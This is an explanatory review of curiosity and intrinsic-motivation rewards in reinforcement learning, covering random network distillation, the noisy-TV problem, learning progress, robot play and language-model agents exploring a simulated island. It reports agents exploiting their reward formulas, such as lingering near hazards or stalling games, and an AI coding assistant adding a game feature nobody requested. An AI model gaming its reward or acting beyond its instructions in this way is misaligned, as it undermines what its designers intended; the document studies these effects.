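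Agents learned to stay alive although the reward had no term for survival. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so replaying it earned little. In *Breakout*, each broken brick made the pattern more complicated, while running out of lives restored the familiar full wall. The humanoid that Groth and colleagues trained had a different reason to stay upright, because falling ended the episode and cut off all further reward. In the games, rewards continued after death, and agents avoided it only because the start was so predictable. If a game opened on a new random level after every death, the same reward formula could encourage dying.

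In two-player *Pong*, one curious agent controlled both paddles, and its rallies grew longer and longer. Eventually they lasted so long that the emulator running the game began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls. The rallies probably grew longer because each one keeps producing new combinations of ball and paddle positions, while a missed ball leads back to a familiar serve.

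OpenAI reports that the agent also tried to prolong the game rather than win it when it played *Pong* against the built-in opponent. Scoring a point earns reward only if the score appears on the screen and the change is hard to predict. Winning also ends the match and brings back the opening scene.

The curious agent outscored agents trained directly on the points in *Bowling*. OpenAI guesses that it was seeking the scoreboard, which flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. Retraining the agent with the scoreboard hidden would test this. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the other agents because they trained on "clipped" points, a common simplification that limits how much any single score can count.

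An agent could also lose what it had learned when little was left to surprise it. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Mario*, then on the third, where it got stuck at a difficult point. It could already predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward. Further training gradually made its policy worse than the one it had learned on the first level.

### The noisy-TV problem

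The robot arm that kept rolling a die in the earlier example shows what researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a TV shows either a black or a white screen, coded as 0 and 1, and each press of the remote picks one at random. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5. It is wrong by 0.5 every time, so even with a perfect model, the agent receives the squared error of 0.25 as a reward for each press.

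With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever has a return of 0.25/0.01 = 25. Suppose looking around a new room gives a reward of 1 at first, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the model learns. Staying in that room forever has a return of about 4.7.

Even with an endless supply of new rooms, the agent may get more reward from watching the TV. If it has to walk 10 steps down a familiar corridor to reach each room, its best strategy is to look six times and move on, which gives an average reward of about 0.15 per step, compared with 0.25 from the TV. If the corridors are only 3 steps long, looking three times in each room gives an average of 0.31, so exploring is better. The TV is therefore more likely to trap the agent in places where other surprises are far apart.

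Burda and colleagues state the general result using another measure of surprise, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. With a perfect model, the average reward equals the entropy of the outcome. A button press that picks one of two screens at random, with equal probability, earns 1 bit, and one that picks among 32 channels in the same way earns 5 bits, so the agent prefers the TV with more channels. A model that is too small or lacks necessary information can keep making errors in the same way even when the outcome isn't truly random.

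Burda and colleagues also put such a TV in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a single point for reaching it. Without the TV, agents trained on that point alone did not find the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the TV and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower with both random and inverse-dynamics features, but in sufficiently long runs some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. Perhaps these agents found the goal by chance, and its point then gave them something better to pursue than the screen.

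Inverse-dynamics features coped with white noise in the earlier test because the noise changed regardless of what the agent did. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) identifies the method's weakness as noise that depends on the agent's actions, as it does when the agent has a remote control. The features have to record that the picture changed so that the network can tell that the agent pressed the button. The world model then has to predict the next picture, which is impossible.

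### Random network distillation

A noisy TV can also arise by accident. Atari researchers often use "sticky" controls, which sometimes repeat the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves. But near the edge of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a repeated step can decide whether the agent stays or crosses into the next room, and the model cannot predict which will happen. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

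OpenAI's account of the research gives three reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

1. The predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. The thing it has to predict is random.
3. The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the answer.

Only the first of these is a sign of novelty. Random network distillation, or RND, removes the other two by changing the question. A "target" network f with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the observations that the agent has collected and tries to produce the same list. The reward is the remaining error:

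r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the answer is not random. The predictor receives the whole observation, so it has the necessary information, and it has the same design as the target, so it can represent the answer. This design does not remove the fourth source of error listed in the research paper, because training may still fail to find a good predictor even when one exists.

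The agent receives a reward based on how unfamiliar a room looks once it enters, so at the edge of a room it no longer has to predict which room it will enter. After many crossings, both rooms look familiar.

In the table below, two of the agents received the game's points plus a curiosity reward, and the third received only the points.

| Average score | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Venture* | *Pitfall!* |
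|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points and RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Points and next-observation error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Points only | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with one kind of curiosity did worse than agents with none, while RND agents beat the average human score. With 1,024 copies of the game running at once, RND agents averaged about 10,000 points and found 20 to 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One longer run found all 24, completed the level and scored 17,500. An RND agent rewarded only for novelty, not for points, consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21.

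These scores depended on more than the reward formula. OpenAI says seemingly small details determined whether an agent never left the first room or could complete the level. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also finds that such choices matter. It treats RND as a simple way to value a situation for the novelty it may lead to, and gets more reliable exploration by using many random networks and keeping the learning networks adaptable.

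Burda and colleagues let the novelty reward continue into the next game when the agent died, so that the agent would still attempt risky moves that might reveal a new room. They did not do this for points, because an agent could then have collected easy points near the start, died deliberately and repeated this forever.

Once an RND agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues, who call this "dancing with skulls", suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The agent has seen far fewer images of itself in mid-air above a skull than standing safely on a platform.

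A reward for novelty can therefore encourage an agent both to stay alive and to linger near danger. In a game, an agent that mistimes a jump loses one life, but a robot that behaved this way near a staircase could break.

RND did not solve planning over long periods. The last room of the first level is behind two locked doors, and the level has only four keys for six doors. The agent has to pass up the reward for opening easier doors and save two keys for the end. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward was too small to encourage this, and that agents did it only rarely, by accident.

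### Is it immune to the noisy TV?

OpenAI said that its design choices made RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This is true of the TV with two screens, because both pictures soon become familiar and the reward falls towards zero. But a screen of static almost never shows the same picture twice. Just 200 black or white pixels can form 2²⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10⁶⁰. The target network's output for each picture is fixed, but the predictor keeps receiving pictures it has never been trained on.

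*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always displayed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the other half displayed 200 new random pixels on every visit. A perfect model guesses 0.5 for each random pixel. The 200 squared errors of 0.25 add up to 50, so the distance between the guess and the picture is √50, or about 7.07, on every visit.

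Bhaskara and Wang let agents explore for 35,000 steps with different rewards, then measured how well each agent's world model predicted the half that could be learned. Guessing 0.5 everywhere would again give an error of 7.07.

| What earned reward | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND error on the picture | 6.84 |
| Visiting rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| Drop in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
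| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND error on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

When RND received the picture, the agent was drawn to the static, and its model learned almost nothing about the other half. When RND received the agent's position instead, the static was no longer part of the input and the problem disappeared. A designer can make this change in a grid, but a robot that relies on a camera may have no such clean measurement.

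*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested RND in three grid-world tasks with rooms, doors and other objects. When random observations that the agent's actions could trigger were added, RND's successes dropped to almost none. Inverse-dynamics curiosity failed too. But in a puzzle with nine buttons, RND explored almost as many configurations with the noise as without it.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) also found that a noisy TV did little damage. An RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV as an agent trying to reach a given target, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the target-seeking agent.

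RND solves one important form of the noisy-TV problem, in which the outcome is random but each possible result becomes familiar. It can fail when the results never repeat, and the harm then depends on how much the noise interferes with the rest of the task.

RND can also give too little reward for something new. A sufficiently good predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. In the original paper, Burda and colleagues tested for this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits. The error on a rare digit was high and fell as they added examples of it. They concluded that ordinary training did not generalise too far.

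Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, found a simple case where RND overgeneralizes. They trained it on points arranged in a ring. The empty middle of the ring was far from all the data, but its novelty score was as low as the score on the ring. An agent using this reward would have little reason to explore the middle.

Their explanation is that the target and the predictor are usually networks of the same kind. The patterns that the target contains are then mostly ones that the predictor learns easily. In their simplified mathematical model, the error left over from each pattern i is proportional to

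(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × qᵢ

where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ is how strongly the target contains it, and λ is a small constant that limits how closely the predictor fits the data. If λ = 1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 9 keeps only 1% of its strength as error, while a hard one with λᵢ = 0.1 keeps 83%. A target with few hard patterns leaves almost no error to use as a reward.

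Jeong and colleagues replaced the target network with a set of random cosine waves and adjusted how quickly the waves varied. Waves that vary faster are harder to predict from nearby points, so gaps in the data keep a higher score. They report better detection of novelty and better performance on Atari games, simulated robot-arm tasks and fixed robot datasets. The change addresses rewards that are too low, not the overly high rewards that static produces.

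### Removing the reward for noise

Another approach is to reward prediction error minus the part that learning cannot remove. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a world model to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. Their reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance. For the TV with two screens, both are 0.25, so the reward is zero. In grid worlds with a TV that the agent could control, their agent explored widely, while one rewarded for prediction error alone did not.

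*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) handles randomness by giving the model some information about the outcome before scoring its prediction. This information is a code that captures what the current situation and action could not have revealed, such as which television channel came up. The reward is the error that remains when the model uses the code to reconstruct the observation. A random choice of channel therefore earns little reward once the model has learned what each channel looks like.

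Bhaskara and Wang's own method, Curiosity-Critic, had the best result in their table. It uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the unavoidable error. At each step, the world model makes a prediction and then trains on what happened. The critic learns to predict the error that remains after this training. The reward is the prediction's error before training minus the critic's estimate. If the estimate for a random square is too low, the agent still earns reward there and returns, which gives the critic more examples to learn from.

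The critic's task was easier than the world model's, since it only had to learn how wrong the predictions would be. Its estimate for the random squares came within 5% of 7.07 after about 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND using the agent's position. The final error was 1.86, modestly better than the 2.35 from random movement. An open grid suits random movement because an agent moving randomly can easily drift into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method with camera images or robots.

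Joseph and colleagues avoided the noise by rewarding disagreement among the predictions of several world models, which estimates information gain. Once the models have seen enough static, they all predict the same average, so the disagreement disappears. In the three grid-world tasks where RND failed, only their method and an older one based on disagreement still succeeded regularly. However, RND explored one robot-manipulation environment faster than their method when there was no noise.

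*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards exploration using features that capture how observations relate over time, without using disagreement or an estimate of noise. Its agent visited every square of a 256 × 256 grid that contained a region of noisy TVs, so the TVs did not trap it permanently, but coverage does not measure how much time it spent watching them.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward improvement in the world model's predictions instead of the errors themselves. They compared their method with six others in a version of MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their version added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that some of the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

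| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Subtracting the predicted variance did not work well here, despite its success in the earlier grid worlds. Hou and colleagues suggest that such methods need a lot of data before they can separate noise from novelty, and that noise dominates the reward until then. In a test with handwritten digits, the variance method at first gave different rewards for random and predictable changes, and both rewards took about 400 training steps to reach zero. Hou and colleagues' method gave similar rewards for both kinds of change from the start, and both rewards reached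 zero after about 150 steps.

Their method also reached a meaningful score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. In MountainCar, its lead over disagreement among models was small compared with the variation between runs, and without noise it explored less than disagreement or inverse-dynamics curiosity. A reward without protection against noise may therefore work better when the designer knows the environment is predictable.

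## Rewarding learning and choosing what to practise

A robot arm rewarded for prediction error can collect reward forever by rolling a die. If it is rewarded for reducing that error instead, rolling the die brings no reward, because practice does not make the next roll easier to predict. The designer then needs a way to measure how much the agent is learning. Information gain measures how much new data change the agent's beliefs about the world, while learning progress measures how much its prediction errors fall.

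### Information gain

Hou and colleagues define the information gain from some data D as

IG = KL(p(θ|D) ‖ p(θ)) = Σ p(θ|D) log₂ [p(θ|D) / p(θ)]

Here θ is a possible version of the world model, and p(θ) and p(θ|D) are the probabilities the agent gives it before and after seeing the data D. The sum runs over all versions. It is 0 if the data don't change the agent's beliefs, and it grows the more they change.

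Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent thinks both equally likely. A tail proves that the coin is fair, for a gain of 1 bit. A head makes the coin twice as likely to be two-headed as fair, for a gain of 0.08 bits. The agent expects heads three times in four, so the expected gain from a toss is 0.31 bits. Once a tail has come up, the expected gain from every later toss is 0, although the agent still can't predict how the coin will land.

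### Disagreement among models

A neural network has far too many possible settings for anyone to calculate the probability of each. A common shortcut is to train several world models on the same data and reward the agent where their predictions differ:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ Varₖ[fₖ(s, a)ᵢ]

In this formula, fₖ(s, a)ᵢ is model k's prediction of the i-th of the n numbers that describe the next state, and Varₖ is the variance across the models. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) explains why this works. The models start from different random settings, so their predictions differ on inputs they have not trained on. Training brings the predictions closer together on inputs like those in the data.

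If three models predict that a block will slide 2, 5 and 8 centimetres, the variance of their predictions is 6. After many pushes they might predict 4.9, 5 and 5.1, and the variance is about 0.007. For a die, the models all end up predicting the average roll, 3.5, so the variance and the reward disappear even though the average squared error is still 2.9.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this reward in an agent called Plan2Explore. An agent can calculate prediction error only after it sees what happened, but it can calculate disagreement beforehand because it needs only the predictions. Plan2Explore therefore uses its world model to find places where it expects high disagreement, then goes there. It learned from camera images on 20 control tasks and had the best results of its time, both without practice on a task and after a little practice. *Learning to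 See through Action* (2026) uses curiosity from a world model more narrowly, to collect experience that improves a robot's vision.

Disagreement between models can be too low or too high. Models with the same design and the same data may all make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent has never visited, so the agent has no reason to go there. Models can also disagree about noise until they have enough data to predict its average, so the agent may waste many early steps on it. A better estimate of information gain would not solve every problem, because even the exact value has proven limits as a reward for exploration.

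### Learning progress

An agent can measure its learning progress using only a record of its past errors. The simplest reward for learning progress is the error before practice minus the error after it. The table shows made-up errors for a robot arm that practises four activities for five sessions each.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pushing a new block:** error | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
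| Reward | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Stacking blocks:** error | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Reward | – | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Rolling a die:** error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reward | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pushing a familiar block:** error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error for the die is 30 times the error for the familiar block, but neither error is falling, so the arm gets no reward for practising with either. The new block gives the most reward at first, and stacking gives more by the fourth session. The arm therefore practises with the new block first and moves on to stacking, though nobody specified that order.

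The arm may never reach the fourth session of stacking, though. After two sessions, stacking has earned it only 0.02, and an arm that always picked the activity with the most progress would drop it. Such agents therefore need to make some choices at random. Real measurements are also noisier than those in the table. The error on a die might fall from 0.34 in one session to 0.26 in the next by chance, which would look like progress. Averaging over more rolls reduces this problem, but the agent then takes longer to notice real learning. If a network forgets one activity while learning another, the agent can also earn reward for relearning the first.

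Hou and colleagues measure progress as the drop in the logarithm of the error. Each halving of the error in the top row then earns the same reward, about 0.69, whether from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.10 to 0.05. The agent keeps earning reward until the error stops falling, so it may spend a long time practising a skill it already performs well.

They also train a second network to predict the error that the previous model would typically make, and compare the new model with that prediction rather than with a saved copy of the old model. A saved copy may predict an outcome correctly by luck, which makes the reward negative even though the agent has learned something. They prove that, with this average error, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the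 inequality is weaker than that, because it allows a large reward with a small gain. The proof also assumes simple, bell-shaped noise.

### The Playground experiment

In the mid-2000s, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris tested learning progress on a real robot. In *The Playground Experiment*, they put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, and it predicted the sensor readings that would follow each action.

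They first had to deal with a flaw in the obvious measure of progress. If the robot watches something unpredictable, with an error of 0.8, and then turns to a blank wall, with an error of 0, its error falls by 0.8 even though it has learned nothing. It could collect this reward repeatedly by turning back and forth.

The robot therefore compared its errors only within similar situations. It began by treating everything as one region. Whenever a region held more than about 250 examples, the program split it in two, choosing the cut that made the outcomes within each half as alike as possible. Each region had its own predictor and its own list of errors, and the robot measured progress there as

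L = average error 15 predictions ago − average error now

with each average covering about 25 predictions. The robot then listed some possible actions and usually took the one whose region promised the most progress. Separate predictors also meant that learning about biting could not erase what the robot had learned about bashing.

After a short period of random movement, the robot concentrated on one kind of action at a time, whether or not it suited the object in front of it. Later it began to bite the toy it could bite and bash the one it could set swinging. Oudeyer and colleagues stress that nobody had built this sequence by hand. But they had given the robot the biting and bashing movements and sensors that could detect the results, so it had to work out which actions suited which toys without having to invent the actions. *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) describes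 a related experiment with a robot and both communicating and non-communicating objects, which explored the idea that children discover communication through play.

### Choosing a goal before a movement

The robot dog chose its next movement directly, which can be wasteful when most movements have no interesting effect. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot in a room with a ball. Most controller settings would never bring the robot into contact with the ball. They suggest the robot first choose a goal, such as a direction and distance to move the ball, and then look for a movement that achieves it.

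If the goal is a displacement g and the ball actually moves by d, the reward is

R = e^(−‖g − d‖²)

If the goal is (1, 1) and the ball moves by (1, 0), the reward is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. For the goal (1, 0), the same attempt would have earned the full reward of 1. The robot stores what happened and can later calculate the reward for any goal, so failing at one goal can teach it how to achieve another.

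The robot may also set itself an impossible goal, such as moving the ball 100 units in a room 10 units wide. It can avoid wasting much time on such goals by choosing goals according to competence progress, which is how much its success at a kind of goal is improving. Competence progress is zero for impossible goals and for goals the robot has already mastered.

Forestier and colleagues tested this on a real humanoid robot, which learned to use one object as a tool to move another. The learning program was simple enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. The robot could learn the hardest skills faster by practising many kinds of goals than by practising only those skills, because the easier skills served as steps towards them. But engineers still had to define the spaces from which the robot picked its goals.

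### Playful Agentic Robot Learning

A language model can propose goals in words, without a list of coordinates. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built a system called RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), in which several language-model agents control a robot arm by writing Python programs. The programs call basic functions, such as finding an object in an image, planning a grasp or closing the gripper. Each round of play in a simulator goes as follows:

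1. A task proposer receives a list of objects, the skills learned so far and the results of recent attempts, and suggests several tasks.
2. A formula scores the tasks, and the system chooses the one with the highest score.
3. Other agents plan the task, write and run a program, check each step and try again after a failure.
4. After a success, the system saves reusable parts of the program in a skill library. After a failure it saves a short lesson, and it may draft a new function to deal with the problem.

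The score is novelty × 4r(1 − r), where r is the success rate. Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the task's pairings of an object with a skill, where n is the number of earlier attempts at each pairing. The factor 4r(1 − r) is highest, at 1, when r is one half, and falls to 0 for tasks that always fail or always succeed.

The system estimates r cautiously, so one lucky success does not make a skill look reliable. Its lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 attempts, a rate of 0.42, but the system estimated r at 0.19. The table shows three candidates from a real round of play.

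| Candidate task | Novelty | r | 4r(1 − r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lift a tissue box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Put a cloth in the open drawer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The system chose the tissue box and failed in all four attempts. It then drafted a function for moving the grasp towards the centre of an object.

The library had no skill for putting something into a drawer, so there were no past successes or failures from which to calculate r. With r = 0, the task would have scored 0 however novel it was, and could never have been chosen. Zhang and colleagues instead use a default of 0.05, which gives a score of 0.19. This is low, but the task can be chosen once the alternatives become familiar. If r stayed the same, three attempts at closing the drawer would reduce that task's score to 0.18.

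The formula averages r over all the skills a task requires, so a new skill can get a much higher score as part of a larger task than on its own. A task that needs one skill at 0.90 and an untried one at 0.05 has an average of 0.475 and scores almost 1, which indicates nearly ideal difficulty. But if both skills have to work, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is under 5%.

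It also rewards a middling success rate whether or not the robot is improving. If the task were to roll an even number on a die, the robot would succeed about half the time however much it practised, so the task's value of 4r(1 − r) would stay near the maximum. The robot would eventually move on only because the task's novelty would fall.

### What the play was worth

Zhang and colleagues gave RATs 50 rounds of play in each of two simulated environments, then tested it on new tasks there. On LIBERO-PRO its success rate was 43.8%, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, a simpler program-writing agent that had not played. On MolmoSpaces the rates were 38.0% and 21.0%. RATs also plans, checks and retries more carefully than CaP-Agent0 during the test, so these gains may not all come from play. Separate comparisons show how much play contributed.

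| Agent at test time | Skills from play | LIBERO-PRO | MolmoSpaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | No | 23.2% | 21.0% |
| CaP-Agent0 | Yes | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| RATs | No | 36.3% | 32.8% |
| RATs | Yes | 44.3% | 38.0% |

The full RATs system's LIBERO-PRO score differs slightly here because this comparison used fewer trials. Play added about 5 to 9 points. Most of this gain depended on choosing good tasks, since skills from randomly chosen practice raised CaP-Agent0's score on LIBERO-PRO by only 1.5 points. Play also used about 30 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. When Zhang and colleagues let CaP-Agent0 use a similar number of tokens for extra attempts during the test, it reached 26.0%, still well below 32.3%.

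The skills did not help everywhere. On MolmoSpaces, CaP-Agent0's success at picking up objects fell from 23% to 14% when it had them. Only 14 of the 27 learned skills were used in those tests, so the robot had practised some skills that the tests did not need.

Some skills transferred to a different simulator, RoboSuite, where they raised CaP-Agent0's average success rate from 40.3% to 49.1%. The success rate for lifting an object with two arms rose from 10% to 34%, although the robot had practised with one arm.

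Zhang and colleagues then used the skills on a real robot without further practice. With skills from LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts at picking up and placing a cube, compared with 24 of 80 without them. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The evidence is stronger for skills from MolmoSpaces, which raised successes at swapping cubes and closing a drawer from 2 to 15 in 60 attempts.

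### A language model with no task

RATs has a formula for choosing what to practise. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent without one. The researchers connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position of everything as text and could move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The island and the conversation were reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. The researchers did 13 runs of 30 hours each.

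The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out pictures and played versions of bowling and basketball. Some ran experiments, such as comparing throws from the ground with throws in mid-air. The runs began identically but soon diverged. One agent reached the island's highest point in its second hour, while another spent most of its time making a different picture each hour, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

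Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play in these runs: rules the agents made up, activities they repeated in new forms, make-believe, and goals that served no further purpose. The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed themselves, and do not explain what in the model produces this behaviour.

The agents received some encouragement from a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored. Five further runs without this file, and with shorter instructions, produced a similar range of activities, so the description was probably not the main cause. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Agents using GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, so a capable language model does not automatically produce varied play. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more time resting or working on their files.

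Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents whose notes were blank. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island has enough cubes for two, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. They had no advantage at building a single tall tower.

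The language model had not changed, so this learning had to be in the notes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents had also discovered that an object thrown during a jump goes much higher, which the designers had not known. An AI coding assistant had added this feature without being told to while writing the island's code. One agent could use the trick to get a block onto the highest point in 60 seconds, but it took 19 minutes after the researchers deleted its notes on the trick.

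The notes also preserved mistakes, since an agent that chooses its own data can act on a false belief without ever testing it. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Another wrote that jumping was useless for climbing and that it should not waste time on it. In 30 hours it never stepped onto a raised platform, so it never collected the experience that would have corrected the note.

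### Matching a zebrafish

The researchers judged play by reading transcripts, with help from another language model. Animals allow a stricter comparison, because biologists can record both their behaviour and their brain activity. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce one behaviour of young zebrafish with an intrinsic reward, without using recordings from the fish in training.

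In the original biological experiment, a device held the fish's head still while moving stripes gave the fish the impression that it was drifting backwards. Swimming did not change what it saw. The fish swam for a while, gave up, and later tried again. During failed attempts, certain neurons signalled the failure, and star-shaped support cells called astrocytes added up these signals until they triggered a pause in swimming.

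Four existing rewards failed to make a simulated swimmer alternate between swimming and staying still: inverse-dynamics curiosity, RND, disagreement and a version of learning progress. The agents ended up either always swimming or always still. These rewards fade as the agent learns, so none gives it a lasting reason to alternate.

The zebrafish study's own reward, 3M-Progress, compares two world models. The agent learns one while swimming freely, and this model then stays fixed. It learns the other in the experiment. The mismatch ε measures how far apart their predictions are, and the reward is

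r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatches. When the agent swims, the fixed model predicts movement but the new model does not, so ε is large. When it rests, the models agree and ε is small. Suppose ε is 1 for swimming and 0 for resting. After a long swim the average is close to 1, so more swimming earns almost nothing, while stopping earns nearly 1. As the agent rests, the average falls towards 0, until swimming becomes the better choice again. The fixed model never adapts to the experiment, so the cycle can continue indefinitely.

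The agent learned to alternate between swimming and resting within 10 million steps. Keller and colleagues then matched each brain cell recorded in fish with the single most similar unit in the agent's network. These units predicted the cells' activity almost as well as one fish's recordings predicted another's.

The designers built in much of what produces the match in behaviour, so it is less surprising than it sounds. They chose the absolute value to encourage switching, added a penalty for effort, and arranged the earlier free swimming so that the agent would rest once it had regained its position. The match with brain activity is more independent of these choices, but it is easier to achieve than the figure suggests. Hadi notes in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a report on a talk about the work, that two patterns account for nearly all the brain activity during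 this behaviour. Inverse-dynamics curiosity predicted about 60% of the variation in brain activity even though it produced the wrong behaviour.

In a later study of fruit flies, Kutscher and colleagues compared 20 intrinsic objectives in a simulated fly and judged a different one, the skill-discovery objective DIAYN, the best match to the real fly. Nine of the 20 produced no turns or turns in only one direction. One test used activity from 8 to 15 seconds before a turn to predict its direction. The predictions were correct 66.5% of the time with recordings from a region of the real fly's brain, 82.1% with DIAYN's network and 65.4% with Never Give Up's.

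Never Give Up is closer to the fly only on that measure. Part of the evidence for DIAYN comes from comparing how well brain activity and movement predict turns. In real flies, brain activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as accurately as movement did. The ratio was the same for DIAYN but slightly below 1 for Never Give Up. DIAYN's separate skills also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, much as individual flies do.

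## Rewarding control and variety

Rewards for control and variety can continue indefinitely, even in surroundings the agent knows perfectly, whereas a reward for learning fades once the agent has learned everything it can. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) present the best-known reward for control as a way to find good places to be rather than a way to explore.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could control what it observes later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For a state s, it is

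E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes next, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender can get through a channel. Here the action is the message sent and the next observation is the message received.

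If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In Belikov's example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. From an open cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Walls reduce the number of possible outcomes, but the first wall may not. If an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, staying put replaces the blocked move as one of its four possible outcomes. Salge and colleagues use a grid where the agent can also choose to do nothing, so staying put is already a possible outcome and a single wall does reduce empowerment.

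| Position | Four moves | Four moves or doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 5 outcomes, 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits | 3 outcomes, 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 outcomes, 1 bit | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |

The same calculation works for sequences of actions. In a maze of 100 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to be closer on average to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covered only five steps.

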